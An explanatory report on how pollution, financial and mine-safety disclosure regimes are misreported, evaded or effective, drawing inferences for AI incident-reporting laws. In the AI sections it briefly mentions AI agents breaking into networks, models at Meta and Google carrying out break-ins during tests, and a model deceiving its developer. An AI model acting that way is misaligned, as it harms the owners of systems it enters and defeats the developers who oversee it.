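The title of the 2024 study overstates what Benford's law can show. If every company in the country reported exactly half of its pollution, the digits would still fit the law, because multiplying all the numbers in a set by the same amount leaves the expected pattern unchanged. Otherwise, a set of figures that passed the test in pounds might fail it in kilograms. An outdated emission factor that makes a whole industry's estimates 50 percent too low is this kind of error, and probably one of the more common ones.

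Honestly reported figures can also fail a Benford's law test. In *The Effective Use of Benford's Law to Assist in Detecting Fraud*, Irwin (2015) analyzed 7,390 reports of chemicals released into South Carolina's rivers and lakes. The digits looked close to Benford's law, but there were too many ones for chance to explain. Irwin suspected that some sites might write 19,999 instead of 20,000. Rounding could have a similar effect, since a site that rounds 960 pounds to 1,000 turns a nine into a one. Irwin lists incomplete data, unrepresentative samples, excessive rounding and fraud as possible causes of a misfit, and says that a digit test alone may not be conclusive.

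A test is more persuasive when it looks for a specific number that companies have a reason to report. Federal rules require public water systems to take costly corrective steps if lead in their water exceeds 0.015 milligrams per liter, and to continue frequent testing if it exceeds 0.005. UMass Amherst describes a study which found that, before the 2016 state of emergency over lead in the water of Flint, Michigan, about 3 percent of medium-sized systems reported levels that rounded to exactly the federal threshold. After Flint drew attention to the problem, these clusters almost vanished, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that pattern.

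### Boeing's chromium

In 2021, ProPublica found a case in which Boeing had reported far too much pollution, although people who distrust self-reported data usually worry that companies will report too little.

Boeing's factory in Portland, Oregon, told EPA it released 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some of these compounds contain hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. EPA assumed that this form made up a fifth of the total, or about 390 pounds in 2016. Elementary schools were downwind of the factory, and ProPublica's map of cancer risk showed one of the worst hot spots in the country there.

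But none of the 39 people the reporter interviewed had heard of a spike, including workers at the plant. For 2016, Boeing had told Oregon's environmental regulator that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium, less than a seven-hundredth of the amount the federal data implied. Oregon requires companies to submit their calculations, and its staff check them. The state's figure was right. The federal one was too high because Boeing had started in 2016 to do only the first step of a mass balance. It counted all the chromium-containing materials it bought but didn't subtract what ended up on its planes or in its pollution controls.

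EPA's checks should have caught a mistake this big. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* says the agency looks for sudden large changes and for figures that differ from those a site gave to other EPA programs. EPA told ProPublica that it had asked the factory about certain figures. The factory said they were accurate, and EPA apparently didn't pursue the matter. The wrong numbers stayed in a public database for years, and nobody protested. When ProPublica asked, Boeing admitted the mistake and said it would file corrections.

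ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 sites that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that replied, 71 percent confirmed their figures and 29 percent noted errors. Some had put a number in the wrong place, and others, like Boeing, had confused what they bought with what they released. After the corrections, several hot spots shrank or disappeared.

ProPublica picked sites with alarming figures, which over-reporting makes more likely, so the 29 percent can't be taken as the share of the whole inventory that is wrong. The 71 percent isn't an accuracy rate either, because those companies only said that their figures were correct, as Boeing had once told EPA. Companies also have much more reason to correct a figure that overstates their pollution than one that understates it. ProPublica acknowledges this, and adds that the prospect of bad publicity may have prompted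 some of the downward revisions.

Sites can revise their reports at any time, and EPA updates the data several times a year to reflect revisions and withdrawals. According to ProPublica, The Intercept found that several sites had edited their figures for ethylene oxide after EPA decided that the chemical's cancer risk was 30 times higher than it had thought. Those edits may have been correct, but if companies recheck their estimates only when the numbers become embarrassing, they will mostly find errors that overstated their pollution, and the reported total will drift downward.

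Corrections don't always go that way. E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* describes a study of 724 large companies' voluntary greenhouse gas reports. The companies later changed 58 percent of their estimates, usually upward. The government can also introduce errors. In 2019, EPA's inspector general warned that public data on hazardous releases from publicly owned sewage treatment plants were not always accurate or consistent, as infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019) reported.

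### From pounds to AI incidents

Nobody has yet tested AI incident reports in these ways, so applying these findings to AI is an inference. The threshold problem should carry over most directly, because it follows from arithmetic. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a cyberattack by an AI agent that causes $1.1 billion in property damage is a catastrophe that the developer must report. If the next year's attack causes $900 million in damage and hurts nobody, the developer may have nothing to report. Reported catastrophes would then fall by 100 percent even though damage fell by only 18 percent. Computing thresholds for AI models can exaggerate a decline in the same way.

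OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning depends on the accuracy of its classifier, much as a factory's pollution estimate depends on its emission factor. If the classifier or emission factor is off by a constant proportion, the reports can look consistent for years even though every figure is wrong.

Benford's law will be of little use for checking AI incident counts. The test needs hundreds or thousands of numbers that range widely in size, and a few developers who each report 3 or 12 incidents a year won't supply them. It might work for usage figures, such as monthly conversations, if many companies had to report them.

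An error as large as Boeing's would be harder to catch in AI incident reports. ProPublica could find Boeing's because the federal reports were public and Oregon had a second set of figures that its staff had checked. The three American states keep AI incident reports secret, so only the company or a small state office could find a similar error.

Pollution is also easier to check than most AI incidents because it is measured in an agreed unit, the pound. A regulator who doubts a factory's figure can, at least in principle, put a monitor on the smokestack, though the equipment may be expensive or miss very small amounts.

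Even so, pounds released are a poor measure of harm. In 2013, a plant in Cantonment, Florida, ranked first among American chemical manufacturers for total releases. When EPA excluded waste in hazardous-waste landfills and deep injection wells, where people are less likely to come into contact with it, the plant fell to 321st. EPA can partly correct for such differences because scientists know a lot about how toxic each chemical is and how it spreads.

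Some harms from AI have natural units, such as deaths, collisions or stolen money, but many don't. There is no agreed way to compare an agent that breaks into a company's network with a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice, or with a model that deceives its developer without doing any damage. A developer that reports ten incidents may have done less harm than one that reports five, and there is no equivalent of a toxicity table for comparing them.

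## Does disclosure reduce harm or move it to where nobody reports?

When reported pollution falls, the sites that report may have become cleaner, or their owners may have moved the pollution to sites that don't have to report. The second case is an example of leakage, the movement of a harmful activity from places or units that must report to ones that don't. A pollutant inventory can't detect leakage because it covers only the sites that must report. To detect it, researchers need figures for both kinds of site from before and after reporting began. Such figures are rare, but they exist for American power plants.

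### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

In 2010, EPA began requiring large industrial sites to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. The usual threshold is 25,000 metric tons a year, about as much as the energy use of 2,200 homes produces. The roughly 8,000 sites that report account for about half of American emissions. The program doesn't limit emissions. Sites certify their own figures, and EPA runs electronic checks on them. EPA can fine a site up to $37,500 a day for violations, but *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) reported that it had not yet taken any enforcement action.

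This threshold should create fewer false improvements than the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) thresholds, because it depends on how much a site emits rather than how much it handles. A site that falls below it must keep reporting until it has stayed under 25,000 tons for five years in a row, or under 15,000 for three, so a plant that drops from 26,000 tons to 24,000 doesn't leave the record right away.

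### Large and small power plants

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied 2,055 power plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.) An older federal database held emissions and output for plants of all sizes, usually every second year, so the researchers could track plants outside the new program. Most of these plants emitted less than 25,000 tons, although some plants that small still had to report because they belonged to other federal schemes, such as the one for acid rain.

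They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in a group subject to a rule with the change in a group that is not. Suppose that reporting plants emitted 2,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity before the program and 1,760 afterward, a fall of 12 percent. It would be a mistake to credit the program with all of it. If the rate at the other plants fell by 5 percent over the same years, something else, perhaps cheaper gas, was probably lowering emissions everywhere. The method subtracts that:

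effect = change at reporting plants − change at other plants = −12% − (−5%) = −7%

The numbers in the example are invented, but the real estimate was also about 7 percent, or 130 pounds per megawatt-hour for an average reporting plant.

The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the program. Nobody can observe that, so the best available check is whether the groups followed similar trends before 2010, and Yang and colleagues found that they generally did.

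Other methods give estimates below 7 percent. Comparing each plant only with its own past gives 5 percent, and calculating emissions from the fuel plants burned, instead of using the figures they reported, gives about 4 percent. The fuel-based calculation covers different years and more plants, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone misreported, but it is a reason to think 7 percent is toward the high end.

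A more serious problem is that gas became cheap relative to coal during the same period. Coal and oil plants in the program were much more likely than those outside it to switch their main fuel. Yang and colleagues argue that the threshold is arbitrary, so only the program should give a coal plant just above it more reason to switch than one just below it. This would be persuasive if they had compared only plants near the threshold. But their sample includes huge coal stations, whose owners may have had far more to gain from cheap gas than the owner of a small oil generator.

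### Information that was already public

Almost all the information the program published about power plants was already public, but finding and cleaning the emissions data took a lot of work. The program published figures every year in a standard format, with a map for looking up individual plants. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the "raised profile" of the information.

It is somewhat surprising that this would be enough. Matisoff (2013), which Yang and colleagues cite, found that state programs for reporting greenhouse gases had no effect on power plants' emissions. Perhaps a national register attracts attention that a state one doesn't. Extending this to AI is an inference, but a government website that put companies' existing safety documents into one comparable format might change the companies' behavior without requiring any new disclosure.

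The evidence that shareholder pressure drove the reductions is mixed. Emission rates fell by about 10 percent at reporting plants owned by publicly traded companies and by 6 percent at the others, but Yang and colleagues found that this difference wasn't statistically significant. They did find a significantly larger reduction, by about 11 percentage points, at plants owned by S&P 500 companies.

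### Dirtier plants below the threshold

Many power companies own both plants that report and plants that don't. The average company in the study owned between five and six plants, about four of which reported. When Yang and colleagues averaged the emission rate over all of a company's plants, the reduction disappeared. Emission rates at non-reporting plants whose owners also had plants in the program rose by 25 to 56 percent, relative to similar plants whose owners had none in the program.

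In the version published in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, Yang, Muller and Liang write that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level". They conclude that companies reallocated emissions to make the disclosed figures look better, which suggests that the companies found disclosure costly.

How much leakage would it take to cancel the benefit? Assume that all plants start with the same emission rate and that none of them changes its output. If non-reporting plants produce a share *s* of the electricity and their rates rise by *r*, then:

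overall change = −7% × (1 − *s*) + *r* × *s*

With a 25 percent rise, the overall change is zero when *s* is 7/32, or about 22 percent. With a 56 percent rise, it is zero when *s* is 7/63, or about 11 percent. The table illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate what happened.

| Share of electricity from non-reporting plants | Overall change if their rates rise 25% | Overall change if their rates rise 56% |
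|---|---|---|
| 2% | −6.4% | −5.7% |
| 11% | −3.5% | −0.1% |
| 22% | 0.0% | +6.9% |

The 25 and 56 percent figures are differences in logarithms, which correspond to increases of about 28 and 74 percent. With those increases, the benefit disappears when non-reporting plants produce about 20 and 9 percent of the electricity, respectively. It would disappear at a lower share if those plants were dirtier to begin with.

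Non-reporting plants probably produce much less than that. At the sample's average emission rate, a plant reaches the threshold of 25,000 metric tons after generating about 27,000 megawatt-hours, while the average plant in the sample generates 1.3 million. Non-reporting plants make up 44 percent of the sample, but even if all of them emitted exactly 25,000 tons, together they would produce only about 1 percent of the electricity. Efficient gas plants could generate more before reaching the threshold, which might raise the share to 2 percent. The first row of the table is therefore the realistic one for the industry as a whole, and in that row most of the reduction remains. Individual companies with many small plants could still have canceled out their own gains.

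This makes it hard to explain by leakage alone why Yang and colleagues found no company-level reduction. Another possible explanation is that the company-level data are too thin to show one. Of the 744 yearly observations, 93 percent come from companies with at least one reporting plant, which leaves about 50 for comparison. When each company is compared with its own past, the usual margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 24 percent. The data can therefore barely rule out a company-level reduction as large as the one at individual plants.

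The evidence for the increase at small plants is also fairly weak. It rests on 407 observations, and the lower estimate, 25 percent, would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. It is also unclear how companies would have caused the increase. The study measures emissions per megawatt-hour, and moving production from a large plant to a small one doesn't necessarily change the rate at either. To raise the small plant's rate, a company would have to burn dirtier fuel there or run the plant less efficiently. Companies can also hide only so much pollution this way, because a small plant that crosses 25,000 tons has to report.

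Leakage can also distort the main comparison. If the program cuts reporting plants' rates by 3 percent and raises other plants' rates by 4 percent, difference-in-differences gives a 7 percent effect, more than twice the real cut. Yang and colleagues checked for this by removing non-reporting plants that belonged to companies in the program. The estimate fell only slightly, to 6.4 percent, so this distortion does not explain most of the measured improvement at reporting plants.

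Leakage could be a bigger problem for AI, though this too is an inference. Small power plants can't replace large ones, because the threshold limits how much they can emit. But the computing threshold in the American AI laws doesn't limit how many people can use a model once it is trained. A company could serve most of its customers with models below the threshold, so the share outside the record could be far more than 2 percent.

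### Factories that could see their rivals' figures

Tomar studied the same program but excluded power plants. Most of the remaining sites, such as cement works and paper mills, had never disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions. The sites began measuring in 2010, and EPA published the first figures in January 2012. Tomar compared the sites with Canadian ones, which had already been reporting to their own government, and found that the American sites' emissions fell by 7.9 percent after publication.

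Canada is a reasonable comparison because its economy and energy market are closely connected to those of the United States. Tomar also adjusted for regional gas prices, which partly addresses the problem of cheap gas. But American sites make up 90 percent of the sample, and many industries in it have no Canadian sites, so the result depends on a fairly small comparison group.

Tomar tested whether companies had produced this result by closing plants or moving production abroad. The reductions were concentrated in industries that can't easily move, such as cement, which is heavy and cheap. Emissions per unit of production also fell by about 7 percent, although that drop was not statistically significant when Tomar included every control. Investment by American companies rose by 2.5 percent of their assets relative to Canadian ones, as expected if they were buying better equipment. These tests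 are good evidence against a shift abroad, but weaker evidence against a shift to smaller American sites, which wouldn't appear in the data.

Tomar's explanation is benchmarking, in which managers judge their own site's performance against other sites' figures. The manager of a cement works probably knows roughly how much cement a local competitor sells. Once the competitor's emissions are public, the manager can work out which plant burns more fuel per ton of cement, and may discover that their own has been wasting money on fuel.

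Several results support this. Differences in emissions between sites in the same industry shrank by 20 to 31 percent, and companies that often looked up their competitors' financial reports made larger cuts. Most convincingly, Tomar found that sites that looked dirty compared with their peers in the figures public at the time later cut their emissions more. More recent figures, which EPA had not yet released, didn't predict the cuts. That pattern is hard to explain unless managers were reading the disclosures.

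Measuring emissions didn't seem to be enough to reduce them. Tomar found that emissions fell significantly only after the figures became public, not when sites started measuring and reporting privately to EPA. This finding is less certain than the 7.9 percent figure, because nobody had recorded most sites' emissions in 2008 and 2009 and Tomar had to estimate them statistically.

Still, the result raises doubts about the American AI laws, which keep incident reports secret much as EPA did with the emissions figures before 2012. If the finding also applies to AI, which is an inference, those reports may change companies' behavior very little unless the state acts on them. Secrecy also prevents benchmarking, since developers can't learn from each other's incidents.

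### Cleaner companies with the same emissions

A 2013 British rule required companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Downar and colleagues (2021) compared industrial sites owned by British companies with those owned by companies incorporated elsewhere, and found that emissions fell significantly at the British companies' sites. Tomar puts the reduction at 14 percent. Europe's emissions trading system already put a price on the sites' carbon and published their emissions, so this rule too made existing information more prominent. The carbon price also makes it harder to isolate the effect of disclosure.

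Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Under Pressure?*, object that studies like this one look only at sites covered by a particular regulation, so they record a reduction when a company moves its emissions elsewhere. They re-examined the American program using companies' direct worldwide emissions from 2007 to 2016. Companies with sites in the program improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than other companies did, but their total emissions did not fall as much.

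Both results can be true because companies grow. If a company's carbon intensity falls by 5 percent while its business grows by 10 percent, its emissions rise by 4.5 percent (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). Total emissions determine the effect on the atmosphere, so a company can report real progress on efficiency while doing more harm than before.

Leakage would also help explain the result, but worldwide totals can't show whether a company moved its emissions or just expanded. When companies didn't disclose their emissions, the data provider, Trucost, estimated them with a model based on their kinds of business, which may miss companies that are unusually clean or dirty for their industry.

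| Study | Comparison | Result | Could it detect leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, by plant | US power plants inside and outside the program | Emission rates 7% lower | No, and leakage would exaggerate the effect |
| Yang and colleagues, by company | Power companies with and without reporting plants | No reduction found | Yes, between a company's own US plants |
| Tomar | US and Canadian industrial sites | Emissions 7.9% lower | Partly, through tests for moves abroad |
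| Downar and colleagues | Sites of British and other companies | Emissions significantly lower | No |
| Bauckloh and colleagues | Companies inside and outside the US program, worldwide | Better carbon intensity, but no larger fall in totals | Yes, but not separately from growth |

The studies of individual sites all find improvement, and the doubts come from studies of whole companies. Leakage would produce this pattern. We would also expect it if disclosure made sites somewhat more efficient while companies kept growing, and if company averages were too noisy to show a modest change. The company studies also don't fully agree. Bauckloh and colleagues found that emissions intensity improved, while Yang and colleagues found no improvement in emission rates. The two studies cover different industries, and a power company's emissions per megawatt-hour are a much more physical measure than a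 conglomerate's emissions relative to its size.

On balance, disclosure probably did make reporting sites several percent cleaner. There is much less evidence that it lowered companies' total emissions.

### Did the Toxics Release Inventory change behavior?

The TRI has a much greater reputation than the greenhouse gas program. Tomar notes that earlier writers credited the TRI with a dramatic decline in toxic pollution. Reported releases fell a lot, but the studies of missing and inaccurate reports show that actual releases may have fallen less.

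Even an accurately measured decline wouldn't show that disclosure caused it. Yang and colleagues could compare power plants' emissions before and after the greenhouse gas program because earlier records existed. Researchers can't do the same for the TRI, because its national figures begin with the program itself. Congress also tightened the regulation of toxic air pollutants in 1990, three years after the first reporting year, so factories had another reason to cut their emissions.

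Some economists have looked at house prices instead. If people learned from the TRI that a nearby factory polluted more than they had thought, homes near it should have lost value. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) found no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts. *Do Environmental Right-to-Know Laws Affect Markets?* (Mastromonaco, 2015) studied five metropolitan areas in California and found that house prices within about a mile of an existing plant fell by up to 11 percent when the plant was added to the TRI.

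The two results may be compatible, because Bui and Mayer used prices for whole zip codes, which could easily hide a loss on the few streets closest to a factory. The studies also cover different states and periods. But neither shows whether the TRI reduced pollution. A fall in house prices shows that buyers noticed the information, but a factory's owner doesn't pay for the neighbors' losses unless those neighbors sue, complain or persuade someone to regulate.

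This fits an argument in the *California Law Review* that disclosure works mainly through its legal consequences. On this view, a published figure is effective because it can lead to a new rule, a lawsuit or a tax, and embarrassment matters much less.

Tomar's results on greenhouse gases give this argument some support. Emissions fell more at sites whose senators favored action on climate change, and at sites whose owners had donated to their House representatives' campaigns. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, the general public or the stock market. None of the 766 letters EPA received about the proposed rule's section on ordinary fuel burning came from investors.

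The larger reductions at power plants owned by S&P 500 companies suggest instead that companies are responding to shareholders. But shareholders also worry about future regulation because it costs them money, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Benchmarking can lead to reductions without either motive if it helps a manager find a way to save fuel. The legal argument probably explains why many companies fear disclosure, but it doesn't explain everything they do with one another's data.

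### How the greenhouse gas record could end

Oil and gas companies did eventually face legal consequences. In 2022, Congress ordered EPA to charge them for methane based on the emissions they reported to the program. According to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), President Trump signed a resolution in March 2025 against the rule for collecting the charge. In July he signed a law that postponed the charge until 2034.

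On September 16, 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories, with 2024 as the last year of data. In the remaining category, oil and gas, it proposed to end reporting for local gas distribution and suspend it for the rest of the industry until 2034, when the methane charge is due to begin. EPA's stated reason is that collecting these figures makes no material difference to its main job, which is to protect people's health and the environment.

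Many oil and gas companies asked EPA to keep the program. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the industry was also pressing the agency to weaken a revised rule for calculating methane emissions. One consultant had predicted that the new method would multiply some companies' reported emissions by four to ten, and another expected a rise of roughly 16 percent. The gas producer EQT cited the rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025.

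The companies' position makes sense if they want an official record that makes them look good. If EPA weakens the rule, reported methane emissions could fall even if actual emissions do not, and the program would still appear to be working.

EPA has not yet finalized the proposal, but it has postponed the reports twice. Companies' 2025 figures were originally due by March 31, 2026. EPA first moved the deadline to October 30, expecting to have finalized the end of the requirement by then (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). On October 8 it moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027. EPA (2026) says the delay gives it more time to consider comments and lets companies benefit from any changes it makes for 2025.

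As of December 2026, companies still have a duty to report, but none has yet had to file its figures for 2025. If EPA finalizes the proposal before March, most of them may never have to. A government can interrupt a record this way just by moving the deadline. Congress could also interrupt the records kept under the American AI laws by overriding those laws, and these records are so new that they might end before showing any trend.

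Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes how some states are expanding their own reporting. That would preserve part of the record, but companies with sites in several states would have new places where they don't have to report. Power plants would remain easier to track because they also report their fuel use to the Department of Energy. Most of the factories in Tomar's study had no public emissions record before the program, and in states without their own rules they could go back to having none.

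## How do companies avoid or soften financial disclosure?

A government can end a reporting program, as EPA has proposed to do for greenhouse gases, but a company can sometimes stop reporting while the program continues. Most of what economists know about this comes from financial disclosure. The United States has required companies to publish accounts since the 1930s, so researchers have had decades to study how companies avoid doing so.

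### What companies must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. After that it files audited accounts every year, unaudited ones every quarter, and short notices about certain events, usually within four business days. Annual reports also describe the company's important lawsuits and the main risks to the business.

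Much of financial disclosure depends on whether information is "material". In 1976, the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, or would think that it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. In 1988, the court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how big it would be. A 10 percent chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $50 million. That is a lot for a company that earns $100 million a year but very little for one that earns $50 billion, so an accident that is material at a startup can be immaterial at Google.

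Companies must answer the questions on the SEC's forms and disclose any facts needed to keep their other statements from misleading people, but they have no general duty to publish all material information.

### Leaving the record

In 1999, the SEC approved a rule for the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system that quoted prices for shares not listed on an exchange. Companies could stay on the board only if they filed reports with the SEC, which many of them had never done. Companies that didn't want to file could instead move to the Pink Sheets, a market with no such requirement. But a company with more than $10 million in assets and more than 500 registered shareholders had to file wherever its shares traded (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

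Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, studied a rule that required companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board to file financial reports with the SEC. They compared companies that already filed with those the rule newly affected. About three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the board rather than start. Filing costs fell hardest on small companies and forced them off the board.

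The rule still made shares in the companies that began filing easier to trade. Companies that had filed all along also benefited from higher share prices and more trading, perhaps because investors trusted the board more once the companies that would not file had gone. But the public learned nothing new about most of the companies the rule targeted. The SEC closed this loophole with an amendment about two decades later. *When Disclosure Pays*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the amendment as the first to tie trading in this market directly to regular disclosure.

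Companies that already file with the SEC can also "go dark", which means they cancel their registration and stop reporting while outside investors keep trading their shares. The law allows this if the company has fewer than 300 "holders of record". Most people own shares through a broker, and the broker usually counts as the holder, so a company with thousands of investors can qualify.

*Why do firms go dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) studied about 480 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004. The number rose sharply after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other companies and made reporting more expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?* gives 67 cases in 2002 and 198 in 2003. Share prices fell by about 10 percent on average when a company announced it was going dark.

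Some of these companies were struggling and could no longer afford the paperwork. But Leuz and colleagues also found signs that controlling insiders had their companies stop reporting to avoid scrutiny, particularly where outside investors had little protection. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Marosi and Massoud, 2007) found that the companies that stopped reporting had more insider ownership, more debt and weaker growth prospects. The fall in share prices fits both explanations, since investors may be reacting to the loss of information or to what they think the company wants to hide.

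How easily companies can leave also matters. Foreign companies found it extremely hard to deregister in the United States until the SEC relaxed its rule in 2007. NBER's *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* reports that more than half of a sample of 144 foreign departures between 2002 and 2008 came after that change. The paper attributes the departures mainly to companies running out of opportunities to grow, which made an American listing less valuable to them.

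When weak companies leave, the average of those that remain improves. Suppose 100 companies file accounts (the numbers are invented). Eighty of them earn a profit of 10 percent on their sales and 20 lose 10 percent, so the average margin is 6 percent. If 12 of the loss-makers go dark, the average for the remaining 88 is:

(80 × 10% − 8 × 10%) / 88 = 8.2%

The share of companies losing money has also fallen, from 20 percent to 9 percent, although no company is doing better. An analyst can avoid this mistake by following only the 88 companies that filed in both years, but still won't know what happened to the other 12. Exits don't always make the remaining companies look better, though. In April 2004, the steel manufacturer Niagara Corp. reported healthy increases in sales and earnings, then announced minutes later that it was going dark.

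### Staying below $75 million

A company can also keep its listing and avoid the more expensive duties by staying small. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess the controls meant to keep their accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The SEC repeatedly postponed both requirements for companies with a "public float" below $75 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) defines the float as the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Congress later permanently exempted most small companies from the auditor's check.

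A company can manipulate its float fairly easily. Suppose it has 20 million shares worth $6 each and its managers own 7 million of them. The public holds the other 13 million, so the float is $78 million. If the managers buy another million shares from the public, the float drops to $72 million and the exemption applies, although the company's factories, customers and accounts have not changed.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies kept themselves under the exemption's size limit while the SEC kept extending the exemption, and found that some did, using several methods. Compared with similar companies, those that stayed under the limit invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also reported lower earnings and announced more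 bad news, both of which tend to hold down a share price.

The exemption therefore changed the contents of the record as well as its coverage. A reader who saw a small company announce a series of disappointments would naturally conclude that business was bad, but the managers may have had a reason to emphasize the disappointments that year. The other methods have economic costs. When a company turns down a good investment to save on audit fees, no disclosure report will show the loss.

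Many companies are below $75 million because they are small businesses, and the study identifies a tendency in a group rather than the motives of any one company, so it doesn't show that most small companies were hiding from auditors. But companies do have an incentive to stay below the threshold. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that compliance costs were 19 percent higher for companies above the exemption than for exempt ones, in a sample of 96 that was not chosen to represent all companies. Relative to their size, smaller companies had higher costs.

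### Deciding that a hack is not material

The third response requires no change to the company. In July 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material or likely material effects on the company. They must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the four days start only once they have decided.

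A company that is still assessing the damage has no fixed deadline and must only avoid unreasonable delay, so the trigger for disclosure is looser than the one in New York's AI law.

In some of the best-known early filings, companies used the section for material incidents to report hacks that they had not found to be material. In January 2024, Microsoft used the new form to report that a Russian state-sponsored group had got into the email accounts of senior leaders. Microsoft said that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to affect its finances. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report a few days later.

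That was probably legal caution, and investors did learn about two serious intrusions. But if companies report every incident under the same heading, readers can't tell which hacks matter. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use a separate section for voluntary announcements when an incident was immaterial or they hadn't yet decided whether it was material. Many did. Anyone who counts only the filings in the mandatory section would therefore see an apparent drop in material incidents after May 2024 that came from this change in reporting.

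A more troubling example is UnitedHealth's February 2024 filing about a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, its subsidiary that processes payments for hospitals and pharmacies. The company reported the attack promptly, and wrote that it had not determined that the attack was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. It could hardly have known so early. The attack delayed prescriptions and payments across the country and exposed the data of about 190 million people. Patients who couldn't fill a prescription that week were harmed before the company knew the cost to shareholders.

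Companies can also obscure past events by describing them as things that might happen. In October 2024, the SEC settled with four companies over how they had described the effects of a large espionage campaign that exploited SolarWinds software. One of them, Unisys, agreed to pay $4 million. According to the SEC, it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data. These cases concerned older disclosure rules, but companies can do the same under any rule that requires them to describe risks.

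The cyber rule also leaves out some AI incidents, because it covers only those that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed company's AI agent breaks into somebody else's network, the company probably doesn't have to report it, however bad the damage, unless its own systems or data are also at risk. The victim would have to report the break-in only if it were also a listed company and the damage was material to its shareholders. Meta and Google are both part of listed companies, but the rule probably did not require either to report the break-ins that their models carried out during tests.

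### Mine safety in financial reports

A rule about mines shows that disclosure to investors can also change behavior for the better. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. According to *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, the SEC's 2011 rules cover specified safety violations, orders and citations, the related penalties and legal actions, and deaths. A company must also file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which requires miners to leave an area where they could be killed.

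The government's mine safety agency already published this information on its own website, so the rule revealed hardly anything new. This makes the rule useful to researchers, because any improvement in safety can't have come from new information.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't. They found that citations and injuries each fell by about 11 percent at the mines covered by the rule, relative to the others. An earlier draft covered 151 registered mine owners and found a 13 percent fall in injuries, according to Woody's summary in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Covered mines also became less productive per worker.

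The three results are more convincing together than separately. Mines report their own injuries, so a fall in injuries might only mean that managers stopped recording them. But citations also fell, and federal inspectors write those. Fewer inspections wouldn't explain that drop, because the study measured citations per hour of inspection. The loss of productivity also suggests that safety improved, since stopping machinery to fix a hazard probably reduces the coal produced per worker, while faking an injury log doesn't.

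The comparison may still overstate the disclosure rule's effect. In April 2010, three months before the law passed, an explosion killed 29 men at a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy, a listed company. Other listed owners may have improved their safety afterward because they feared ending up like Massey, or because inspectors were watching them more closely.

Christensen and colleagues think people reacted to information that was already on a government website because the financial reports made investors more aware of it. Few fund managers look up individual mines in a safety database, but they read the filings of companies they own. Evidence from mutual funds' holdings and from share prices supports this explanation. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39 percent of its value on average when it disclosed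 an imminent danger order. For a company worth $2 billion, that is $7.8 million, while the fine for most safety violations at the time could not exceed $70,000.

This fits the power plant study, which also found that republishing information had an effect. Power companies may have let their unreported plants get dirtier, but a mine owner covered by the SEC's rule has to report the safety records of all its American mines, so it has no unreported ones to neglect. To avoid disclosing a mine's record, the owner would have to sell the mine or stop reporting to the SEC.

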